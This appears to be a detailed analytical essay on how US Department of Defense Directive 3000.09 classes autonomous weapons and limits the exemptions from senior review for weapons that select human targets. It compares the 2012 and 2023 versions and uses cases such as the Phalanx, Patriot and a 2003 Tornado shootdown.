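# Human targets in the exemptions and operator-selection rules of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

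## What the directive is and how it classes weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can carry out some or all of an attack without a person guiding them. It classes these weapons by what the operator decides, sets design and testing standards for all of them, and requires some to pass senior review, an extra approval by three top Pentagon officials. It does not ban any weapon. Two of its rules bear on human targets. Some defensive weapons that choose their own targets under an operator's supervision can skip senior review, but only if those targets are equipment. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, which also exempts it from senior review, only if an operator has selected what it attacks, whether that is a soldier, a tank or a radar.

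### Status and history

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order of the Department of Defense, not a statute or a treaty. Under the Department of War's *DOW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs such documents, a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority within the department. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) A directive on a subject like this needs the approval of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. To direct the public or another agency, the department must do so through the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal agency rules. Directive 3000.09 therefore binds the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, but not drone manufacturers or allied armies.

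Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. No country had adopted a formal policy of this kind before, as Gregory Allen noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Later copies of the 2012 version are dated 8 May 2017 because of an administrative change that updated organizational titles and references without changing the rules.

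Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. The department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed the update to changes in the department and in the world, and to the department's own deadlines for reissuing directives. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted an unnamed official who told the Pentagon's news service that it was "a clarification, not a major change". That description is roughly right for the definitions but less so for the exemptions from senior review. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote a line-by-line commentary, *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), in which he found the essence of the review process largely unchanged but several exemptions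 wider than before. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to produce a further update, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Both versions aim to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines these as force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A weapon that lawfully kills exactly the people its commander meant it to kill has not failed in this sense. Most of the directive is about making weapons do what commanders intend, and a few words in the exemptions give human targets special treatment.

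The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance or mines. The exclusion of mines matters for human targets because an anti-personnel mine goes off under whoever steps on it, without an operator choosing that person.

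### The definitions

A semi-autonomous weapon system, in the Department of Defense's 2023 wording, is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The familiar example is the fire-and-forget missile: a gunner picks out a tank and launches, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. A semi-autonomous weapon can do a good deal more than steer. It may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The operator has to keep the decision about which targets to engage. (How precise that decision must be is a harder matter, and much turns on it.)

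Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. Israel's decades-old Harpy drone fits this definition. According to CSIS, in autonomous mode it circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then dives at the source. A person chooses where and when to launch it, but not which radar it attacks. The Harpy uses conventional software, but it still qualifies because neither version of the directive makes artificial intelligence part of the definition.

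The remaining term, operator-supervised autonomous weapon system ("human-supervised" in the 2012 version), describes an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. The definition does not require that the operator be able to prevent the first shot, or any particular shot. The standard example is the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships. It has several modes with different degrees of autonomy, and when it engages incoming missiles automatically, the crew watches and can stop it.

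The definition of an autonomous weapon in the directive's glossary expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, because they too select and engage targets with no further input after activation. A supervisor can veto an engagement but does not choose the target. Many writers instead treat semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons as three rising levels of autonomy, usually labelled "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Just Security describes three levels of this sort, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones.

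Senior review is the default for every autonomous weapon, including supervised ones, which avoid it only if they fit a listed exemption. Giving a person an off switch is not enough to exempt a weapon that selects people as targets, though someone who thinks of supervised weapons as a separate middle category could easily conclude that it is.

An observer also cannot tell a weapon's class from its hardware, because the definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and not on how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole mission alone. According to Just Security, however, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. A weapon's class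 can also be hard to determine after an attack. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. The missing data link does not settle the matter, since a missile that homes on a target its gunner chose needs no link either. The classification depends on whether a person had selected those fighters before the drone began operating without a link.

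### The flow chart

The 2023 version added a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It begins when someone proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or for fielding (making it available for operational use). Four questions follow:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the system, because it does not differ substantially from what the officials approved, or is the system for semi-autonomous use only?
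2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon against materiel, the military's word for equipment, that defends platforms or installations with people in them against attacks that are time-critical or that come in overwhelming numbers?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon against materiel that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against materiel?

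A yes at any point sends the weapon into the ordinary acquisition process, where the directive's testing and design standards still apply and a legal review is still required. A weapon that gets four noes goes to senior review. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If the reviewers approve the system, it rejoins the ordinary process. If they do not, the instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

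Suppose the Army proposes a sentry gun that detects people approaching a base and shoots them, while a guard watches a screen and can switch it off. The gun selects its own targets, so the answer to the first question is no (assuming no earlier approval). The answer to the second is also no because, although the gun is supervised and defends an installation, its targets are people, not materiel. The other two questions don't exempt it either, so it goes to senior review. If the designers change the gun so that it fires only at a person the guard has selected, the answer to the first question becomes yes and the gun no longer needs senior review, even though the target is still a human being.

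The chart doesn't show that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive all the senior review requirements for a weapon in cases of urgent military need.

### The "human in the loop" belief

Many people, including some in the military, believe that US policy requires a human in the loop for every attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Pelini said that existing department policy required a person somewhere in the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. DefenceTalk's *US DoD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) carries the department's own news story about the briefing, which presents the requirement as fact.

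Allen replied for CSIS that Pelini "is simply wrong." The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy, Allen wrote, and the directive contains no such requirement under another name. An autonomous weapon must either pass senior review or fit an exemption. The mistake was serious because Pelini was an officer responsible for counter-drone requirements. Defending a base against a drone swarm is close to a standard example of what the exemption for supervised weapons covers, so he thought policy forbade something that it allowed without senior review.

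Pelini cited department policy, and the directive's text supports Allen on that point. Still, operators in 2021 may well have had to authorize every shot. According to the news story, the requirement came from rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire, and commanders can make those rules stricter than the directive.

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a narrower claim in April 2021. He said that when a weapon is going to kill a person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process", and he thought this was well within current policy. Allen denied that any such requirement was official policy, and the text again supports Allen. But Murray was closer to correct than Pelini. No exemption covers a weapon that selects people by itself and kills them, so under either version of the directive such a weapon needs senior approval or a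 waiver. According to Allen, no part of the department had even sought senior approval by 2022, which can make the requirement look like a prohibition from inside the organization.

The confusion has continued since the 2023 version was issued. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. A few months later Just Security said the "natural reading" of the directive was that the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but noted that the department had never said so directly. The directive makes approval a condition, but its text can't establish whether officials have ever granted it.

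### Human judgment and the law of war

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop. The phrase is the same in both versions of the directive, and Scharre calls it a centerpiece of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

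The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment here means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. For example, a commander who is satisfied that the only radars in a stretch of desert belong to the enemy, and sends a Harpy-like drone over it, has exercised judgment hours before the drone finds anything. The directive makes the standard more concrete by requiring operator training, an interface that operators can readily understand, and realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. The 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else to break off or ask the operator for further input. Scharre infers that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and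 geography.

Neither version defines "appropriate". The omission is deliberate. A US government paper of 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This flexibility makes sense, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate over each intercept, and a rule strict enough for a rifle would disable the ship's defenses. The drawback is that the standard sets no minimum. Two officials can disagree about whether the guard at the same sentry gun exercises enough judgment, and the directive gives them no way to settle it. On its face, the standard is also no stricter when the target is a person.

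The law of war sets firmer limits. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and may not target civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. They must also spare anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), meaning a fighter who has surrendered, been captured, or become unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. Other enemy combatants are lawful targets, so the law does not forbid aiming a weapon at people as such.

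For every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, whatever its class, the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive both require a legal review before the Department of Defense acquires it. Both also require anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war. A gunner with a fire-and-forget missile can see a soldier's raised hands before firing, but a commander who launches a weapon that will find its own human targets an hour later has to judge in advance whether it will reliably hold fire when someone surrenders.

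## Which supervised defensive weapons skip senior review

The US military had used machines to select and shoot down missiles and rockets for decades before it had a policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version of the directive largely left those defenses alone. Its paragraph 4.c.(2) exempts a human-supervised autonomous weapon from senior review if the weapon meets conditions about its targets, the attacks it responds to and the things it protects. The 2023 version relaxes some of these conditions and adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

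### The weapons that fit the 2012 exemption

The clearest example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that an operator normally controls the gun directly. When more threats approach than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a person could. Navy crews have used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

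The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, which fires interceptor missiles from the ground, have automatic modes for the same purpose. Breaking Defense describes an operator, overwhelmed by a massive salvo, telling the computer to pick its own targets. The Army has used a land-based version of the Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds fired at its bases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and drones like the Harpy among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. Paragraph 4.c.(2) names no weapon, but its conditions closely describe the first three. The Harpy falls outside those conditions because it searches for radars instead of stopping an attack, so long service alone does not exempt a weapon from senior review.

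### The 2012 conditions

A weapon must be human-supervised to qualify for the exemption. The directive's 2012 version sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene and no limit on how many engagements one operator can watch. These omissions matter most in the emergencies that the exemption is for. A Phalanx crew with a missile seconds away can shut the gun off if it starts firing at the wrong thing, but the crew can't check each target first. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) applies the term "fully autonomous" both to weapons without a supervisor and to weapons whose supervisor has too little influence to count. By that standard, some weapons that the directive counts as human-supervised would be fully autonomous.

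Supervised defensive weapons may select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". This exception is part of a list of what the weapons "may be used" for, and the next paragraph, 4.d, requires three senior officials to approve weapons intended for uses outside that list. A weapon that selects humans therefore needs senior review but is not banned. The exception applies only to what the weapon selects, so it does not cover the death of a person inside a vehicle that the weapon selected.

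The weapon must be for "local defense", specifically to intercept attempted attacks. Neither version defines "local", but "intercept" is fairly clear. The word covers shooting down a rocket on its way to a base, but not firing back at the truck that launched it, even if destroying the truck would prevent the next launch. On this reading, an autonomous gun designed to hit launch trucks would need senior review, even though it would also protect the base and aim only at equipment.

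The attacks must also be "time-critical" or "saturation" attacks, terms that the glossary does not define either. In ordinary military usage, a time-critical attack gives the crew too little time to choose targets, such as a single missile skimming over the sea. A saturation attack involves too many incoming weapons for the crew to handle, such as a swarm of slow drones, even if the crew could handle any one of them. In either case, the defense would fail if an operator had to pick every target, which is the best argument for exempting the weapon. A gun meant for single, slow drones does not obviously qualify, because the operator has plenty of time to choose.

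Finally, the weapon must provide "static defense of manned installations" or "onboard defense of manned platforms" (ships, aircraft or vehicles). Scharre reads this as requiring people to be in the same place as the weapon, so that they have physical control of it and can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. The text supports that reading more clearly for platforms than for bases. An onboard weapon is on the platform with the crew, but the 2012 version never expressly requires a weapon that defends a base to be inside the base, though the words "static" and "local" suggest that it should be.

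### Why the exemption leaves people out

Neither version of the directive gives a reason for leaving human targets out of the exception. Scharre led the 2012 drafting, but his line-by-line commentary covers the exception's wording, not its purpose. Horowitz comes closest to giving a reason, though he writes as an official who worked on the 2023 version, not as an original drafter.

According to Horowitz, the systems that protect bases and ships skip senior review because existing review processes are enough to ensure their safety. In a separate passage on which autonomous weapons are technically plausible, he argues that it is easier to imagine demonstrating an algorithm that accurately targets enemy ships or planes than one trained to attack individual people. He finds it harder still to imagine a machine judging whether a particular person is a combatant and therefore a lawful target.

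Horowitz does not connect these two points, but together they make a reasonable case for the exception. The department has used its ordinary process for decades to review weapons that shoot at missiles and aircraft. There is no comparable public record for weapons that must distinguish combatants from civilians, so an additional review by senior officials makes sense.

Military need may also have been a factor. Missiles and drones can arrive too fast or in numbers too large for a crew to handle. People on foot rarely do, so an operator usually has time to select them. The exception would hamper defenders mainly in unusual cases, such as a massed infantry assault on a small outpost.

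Short descriptions of the exemptions tend to omit the limit on targets. Horowitz describes the exempt weapons as systems that protect bases and ships "from various forms of attack", plus non-lethal systems, and says the Phalanx needs no senior review because it is "purely defensive". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) calls the exempt autonomous technologies "more defensive in nature". The Army's hypothetical sentry gun is also purely defensive, but it would need senior review.

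### The exemptions side by side

The table compares the 2012 exemption for defensive weapons with the 2023 exemptions that cover autonomous weapons. The exemption for non-lethal force was also in the 2012 directive, in nearly the same words, as paragraph 4.c.(3).

| Condition | 2012, 4.c.(2): crewed bases and platforms | 2023, 1.2.d.(2): crewed bases and platforms | 2023, 1.2.d.(3): uncrewed vehicles and vessels | 2023, 1.2.d.(4): non-lethal, non-kinetic force |
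|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the weapon may select | Anything except humans | Materiel | Materiel | Materiel |
| Operator supervision | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Local defense only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What the weapon may protect | Manned installations and platforms | Installations with personnel; platforms with people on board | Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations | No defensive purpose needed |
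| Networked defense from elsewhere | Not mentioned | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lethal force | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

The change from "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" to "materiel targets" makes little practical difference. Scharre considers the substance the same because an exempt weapon may still target aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, but not people. The 2012 version already used "materiel targets" in its non-lethal exemption, and the 2023 version extends the phrase to the defensive weapons. The new wording may be slightly narrower, because a building is not a human and is not normally materiel either, but a weapon that intercepts attacks does not need to target buildings.

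Readers are less likely to mistake the limit on targets for a ban on weapons that select people in the 2023 text, because paragraph 1.2.d lists weapons that do not require senior review, whereas the 2012 paragraph listed what weapons "may be used" for.

The flow chart in the 2023 version has a question about crewed installations and platforms that mentions time-critical and saturation attacks but leaves out "local defense", so a program manager who used only the chart would miss that condition. The Department of Defense says only that the chart "can help determine" whether a weapon needs senior review, so the fuller text should prevail.

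### Networked defense

Since 2023, an exempt weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it protects. The exemption for installations now includes "networked defense", even where the weapon is somewhere else, and the exemption for platforms covers "onboard and/or networked defense". For example, an interceptor battery on one hilltop can protect a base several miles away, with its operator at a third site.

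The 2023 wording looks partly like a clarification. Aegis destroyers commonly escort aircraft carriers, and "onboard defense" is an awkward description of one ship shooting down a missile headed for another. The change goes further for land-based weapons, and Scharre counts it as an expansion of the exemption because no one has to be close enough to turn the weapon off by hand.

Breaking Defense notes that if the network fails and nobody is on site, the weapon can still fire. That could save lives when an enemy has jammed American communications before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The exemption still requires supervision, so it would not cover a remote weapon whose operators could not intervene in time.

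The 2023 version also keeps the words "local defense" while allowing the weapon to be elsewhere. These are consistent if "local" describes the area under attack rather than the weapon's position, but the directive does not specify how large that area can be.

### Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) is entirely new. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel to defend "operationally deployed" vehicles or vessels with no crew, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. Scharre points out that under the 2012 version, the department needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vehicle. It can now do so without special approval.

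Scharre also noticed that the new paragraph omits the phrase limiting the older exemption to local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. That phrase also requires the weapon to intercept an attempted attack, and the loss of this requirement may matter most. For example, an uncrewed ship might operate off a hostile coast while an operator monitors it through a data link. If a missile approaches, the ship's weapon can shoot it down, which would also count as interception on a crewed ship. But the new paragraph arguably also exempts a weapon that finds and destroys the missile launcher on shore, because that defends the ship too. A weapon that protected a crewed ship in the same way would need senior review.

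Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, made a related argument to Breaking Defense in February 2023. He said the exemption relies heavily on the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. In his example, the military could give a supply-carrying robot dog an autonomous cannon without senior approval because an enemy might attack the dog. If the dog then happened to wander near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fight them.

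Kallenborn's reading stretches the text, but the text does not rule it out. The operator would have to be able to stop the cannon before unacceptable damage occurred, and a program office that bought the robot to hunt tanks could not honestly call its purpose defensive. The hard cases are vehicles that go somewhere dangerous for a good reason and then shoot whatever threatens them.

Horowitz imagines the Air Force authorizing a second generation of its collaborative combat aircraft, which are drones that fly with crewed aircraft, to find and shoot down enemy bombers. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would not cover this because it is an attack mission. The exemption might apply if the Air Force instead allowed the drones to fire only on fighters that threatened them, and kept an operator in a position to intervene. But a fighter can be a threat long before it fires, and the exemption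 does not require the drone to wait until it does.

The directive does not explain why the limits are missing. One possible reason is practical. An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to deal with a slow threat, such as a lone boat coming alongside, so an exemption confined to fast or massed attacks might leave it exposed. (If people climbed from the boat onto the vessel, a weapon that selected them as targets would be outside the exemption.)

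Oddly, the department has more freedom to protect its machines with autonomous weapons than to protect its people. A patrol on foot in open country is neither an installation nor a platform. Suppose a robot vehicle travels with the patrol and carries a supervised gun that shoots down drones. The 2023 wording seems to exempt the gun from senior review if its purpose is to protect the vehicle, but not if it is to protect the soldiers walking beside it.

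### Non-lethal weapons

Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, provided they comply with the department's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. (Kinetic force works through physical impact or explosion.) The exemption requires neither a supervisor nor a defensive purpose. A system that finds and jams enemy radars without further input from an operator would qualify.

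The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. The word "some" matters because the 2012 glossary defines electronic attack to include antiradiation weapons, which home in on radars and can destroy them, as well as attacks on personnel. This exemption does not cover a Harpy, which blows up the radar it finds, or an electronic weapon aimed at people.

The conditions exclude rubber bullets, which are non-lethal but kinetic. The US military's Active Denial System, which heats people's skin with a beam to drive them back, is designed to be non-lethal and is not kinetic, but its targets are people. If the department built a version that selected its own targets, that version would need senior review, even with a supervisor ready to switch it off.

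The exemption for non-lethal weapons also excludes those that target people, which suggests the drafters had some unstated concern about machines choosing human targets at all. If they had worried only about machines killing the wrong people, they could have exempted non-lethal weapons regardless of target, though weapons designed to be non-lethal do sometimes kill.

### Intended use

Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the department intends to use it, not on everything it could do. Both versions apply the exemptions to weapons "intended to be used" in the listed ways. Suppose a counter-drone gun's camera and software can recognize people as well as drones. If the department intends the gun to select only drones, it meets the limit to materiel targets, and the exemptions do not require the manufacturer to remove the ability to recognize people.

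A test based on capability would be hard to apply, because nearly any gun that can hit a drone can hit a person. It might also discourage the use of software that recognizes people, which can help a weapon avoid them. The weakness of relying on intent is that a program office can easily declare an intention and later change it, though the directive has some safeguards against this.

Under the 2023 version, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must make sure that acquisition guidance requires a documented determination that a weapon falls within an exemption. The documentation should come before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box that officials must check. Under the 2012 version, the acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. The directive still does not specify who makes the determination,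 and Human Rights Watch asked for clarity on this in its assessment of the 2023 version. A new working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a military service or defense agency asks it to.

A change of purpose can also end an exemption. If engineers modify the counter-drone gun to select people as targets by itself, the modified gun needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding, even if the original is already in service.

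Once a weapon is in the field, responsibility passes to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct US operations in a region or for a worldwide function. Both versions of the directive require them to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. They must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and operator training.

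Attackers on foot might break through the perimeter of a base that the counter-drone gun protects. If the gun's design and approval allow an operator to aim it at people, the operator may select the attackers and fire, subject to the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander may not set the automatic mode to select them without approval from the senior reviewers. The commander can't apply directly for a waiver either, because the 2023 version lets only three under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff request one.

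Because of this duty, the intended-use test continues to matter after a weapon enters service. However, the duty applies to commanders, and the exemptions do not require a weapon to be physically unable to select people.

### Clarification or expansion

Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the changes in the 2023 version were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense.

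Calling the change a clarification is accurate for weapons that select people, since neither version exempts them, but it is an understatement for weapons that select equipment. The 2012 paragraph applied only to manned installations and platforms, so the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed ones is new. Such weapons used to need approval from three senior officials and no longer do. Kallenborn concluded that this "definitely makes autonomous weapon use much easier in general", and the text supports that conclusion on the narrower question of which weapons can avoid senior review.

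The new documentation requirement makes it harder for a weapon to miss senior review by mistake, and the more detailed rules on modifications make it harder to use an old approval to cover a new use. But clearer rules can speed development. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would know what they had to do to get a weapon approved.

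Human Rights Watch wrote that the directive recognizes the difference between weapons that target people and those that target equipment, but "primarily by loosening rules for the latter". It conceded that the exception for defensive weapons "may be legitimate". It mistakenly called the exempt weapons semi-autonomous, but its argument does not depend on the label. It objected that the directive still allows autonomous weapons that target people if they pass senior review, and that officials can waive even that review.

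The criticism describes the structure of the exemptions correctly. The 2023 version widened the exemption from senior review for weapons that select equipment, but did not add a matching restriction for human targets. The change can still affect people, because equipment often has people in it. Kallenborn's robot dog would lose its exemption if its cannon were meant to select a soldier, but it could fire at a tank and stay exempt, and Breaking Defense pointed out that tanks usually have people inside.

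## People inside or near a materiel target

The 2012 exception for "selecting humans as targets" and the 2023 limit to "materiel targets" both deny the exemption to a gun that selects a person on foot. But most tanks, ships and helicopters have people in them, and neither version of the directive explains how its limit on targets applies to those people.

### What counts as materiel

The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary relies on the *DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* for the definition of materiel, which is "all items necessary to equip, operate, maintain, and support military activities", whether for administrative or combat purposes. That includes field kitchens as well as rockets and helicopters. The definition comes from logistics doctrine, which is about what forces need to buy, move and repair, so it does not deal with occupants. Under this definition, a helicopter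 is materiel whether it is sitting in a hangar or flying with four people aboard.

The definition fits civilian property less well. An army truck plainly supports military activities, but a pickup that a bomber bought last week does so only because the bomber is using it to attack. The 2012 phrase avoids this problem because it covers every possible target except humans, so it doesn't matter who owns the pickup or what it is normally used for.

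Both versions also depend on the meaning of target selection. The Department of Defense's 2012 glossary defines it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", and the 2023 glossary defines it as the identification of a target for engagement. Under either definition, a person whom the engagement will kill is not necessarily a selected target.

### Two readings of a crewed target

On the more permissive reading, a weapon that identifies a helicopter as its target has selected the helicopter but not its crew, even though the crew will probably die. Scharre's commentary supports this reading, since it lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects that exempt weapons may target, without mentioning crews. Most military aircraft and vehicles had crews when he led the 2012 drafting, so it would be strange to list both without a caveat if he meant only uncrewed ones. Horowitz draws a similar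 line between targeting ships or planes and targeting individual people.

In its examples of a specific target group, the 2023 glossary also describes normally crewed targets by their hardware: a flight of enemy aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels.

Patriot began as a defense against aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007). The Phalanx defends against aircraft too. The exemption fits both weapons, so if its drafters had meant to exclude crewed aircraft, they would probably have said so.

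The narrower reading is based on the likely purpose of the limit. If the drafters worried about machines deciding to kill people, it should matter little whether the software labels the target "helicopter" or "four people in a helicopter". The word "intercept" also suits a rocket better than a truck. Human Rights Watch's 2013 review gives this reading some support. It compares the exempt weapons to systems that sense "an incoming munition, such as a missile or rocket" and respond automatically. Its examples are the Phalanx, the Army's land-based version and Israel's Iron Dome. But Human Rights Watch was explaining why these weapons worried it less than others, and it did not consider whether a crewed aircraft could be a materiel target.

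The permissive reading fits the text better. The narrower reading is mainly an argument about what the rule should have been, but it does expose a difficulty. If a weapon can select a helicopter without selecting its pilot, perhaps it can also select a rifle without selecting the soldier carrying it, which would leave almost nothing of the limit on selecting humans.

One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the weapon would fire at the same object with nobody in it or holding it. A gun that shoots down attacking helicopters would presumably also shoot down a remotely piloted one. But a rifle lying on the ground isn't attacking anyone, so a gun that fired at rifles would have to detect people holding them. The directive contains no such test, but something like it seems necessary for "materiel" to include aircraft but not infantry.

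### One gun and five targets

Suppose the Army wants a gun to defend a staffed base. In automatic mode, the gun selects and fires at targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The table shows whether the Army could develop and field the gun for each kind of target without senior review.

| Target the gun would select | 2012 version | 2023 version | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
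| Incoming rocket | Exempt | Exempt | None |
| Uncrewed attack drone | Exempt if the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Same | A single slow drone may not qualify |
| Crewed helicopter attacking the base | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Neither version mentions people aboard |
| Crewed truck driven at the gate | Probably exempt | Probably exempt, with more doubt about a civilian truck | Whether the truck is materiel, and whether its approach is time-critical |
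| Attackers on foot | Needs senior review | Needs senior review | None |

The condition about the kind of attack applies to the helicopter as well as the drone. The exemption would not cover the gun if the Army intended it to shoot at any enemy helicopter within range, even one that was only passing by.

The truck is the hardest case. Under the 2012 directive, it seems to be enough that the gun selects a truck and not a human. Under the 2023 directive, the truck must also be materiel, and the dictionary definition covers an ordinary civilian vehicle only if read generously. Scharre would probably accept the truck, since his list of permissible targets includes vehicles without qualification. But if guards can watch the truck approach down a long straight road, an operator may have time to select it, and then the attack is arguably not time-critical.

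Applying the exemption to vehicles is also difficult in practice. A rocket's path shows that it is heading for the base, but a truck speeding toward a gate may be carrying a bomb or its brakes may have failed. Because the exemption is for intercepting attempted attacks, the gun's software would have to infer what the driver is trying to do. That is close to the judgment about individual people that Horowitz doubted machines could make, even though the target is formally a vehicle.

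Suppose the truck stops and the attackers jump out. The gun can continue to engage the truck if it is still part of the attack, and rounds aimed at the truck may hit the people beside it. The exemption does not let it go on to select those people by itself, so that choice falls to the operator. (A crew that climbs out to surrender is a separate problem, which the limit to materiel targets does not address.)

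It is also unclear whether aiming at a vehicle's driver counts as selecting a human target. A gun might identify a truck as its target and then aim at the windshield, because hitting the driver is the quickest way to stop the truck. The truck is still what the gun identified for engagement, so it arguably remains the selected target under the 2023 definition. But software that finds the driver in order to shoot them comes very close to selecting a human.

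### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In two accidents during the invasion of Iraq, nine years before the first version of the directive, Patriot systems meant to shoot down missiles killed people in aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the directive's terms.

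Late on 22 March 2003 (early the next morning in Kuwait), a British Tornado was descending toward its base after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The crew fired, instantly killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

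The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists several contributory causes. The computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, not the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a relayed radio link to battalion headquarters. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was isolated, not because it fired by itself.

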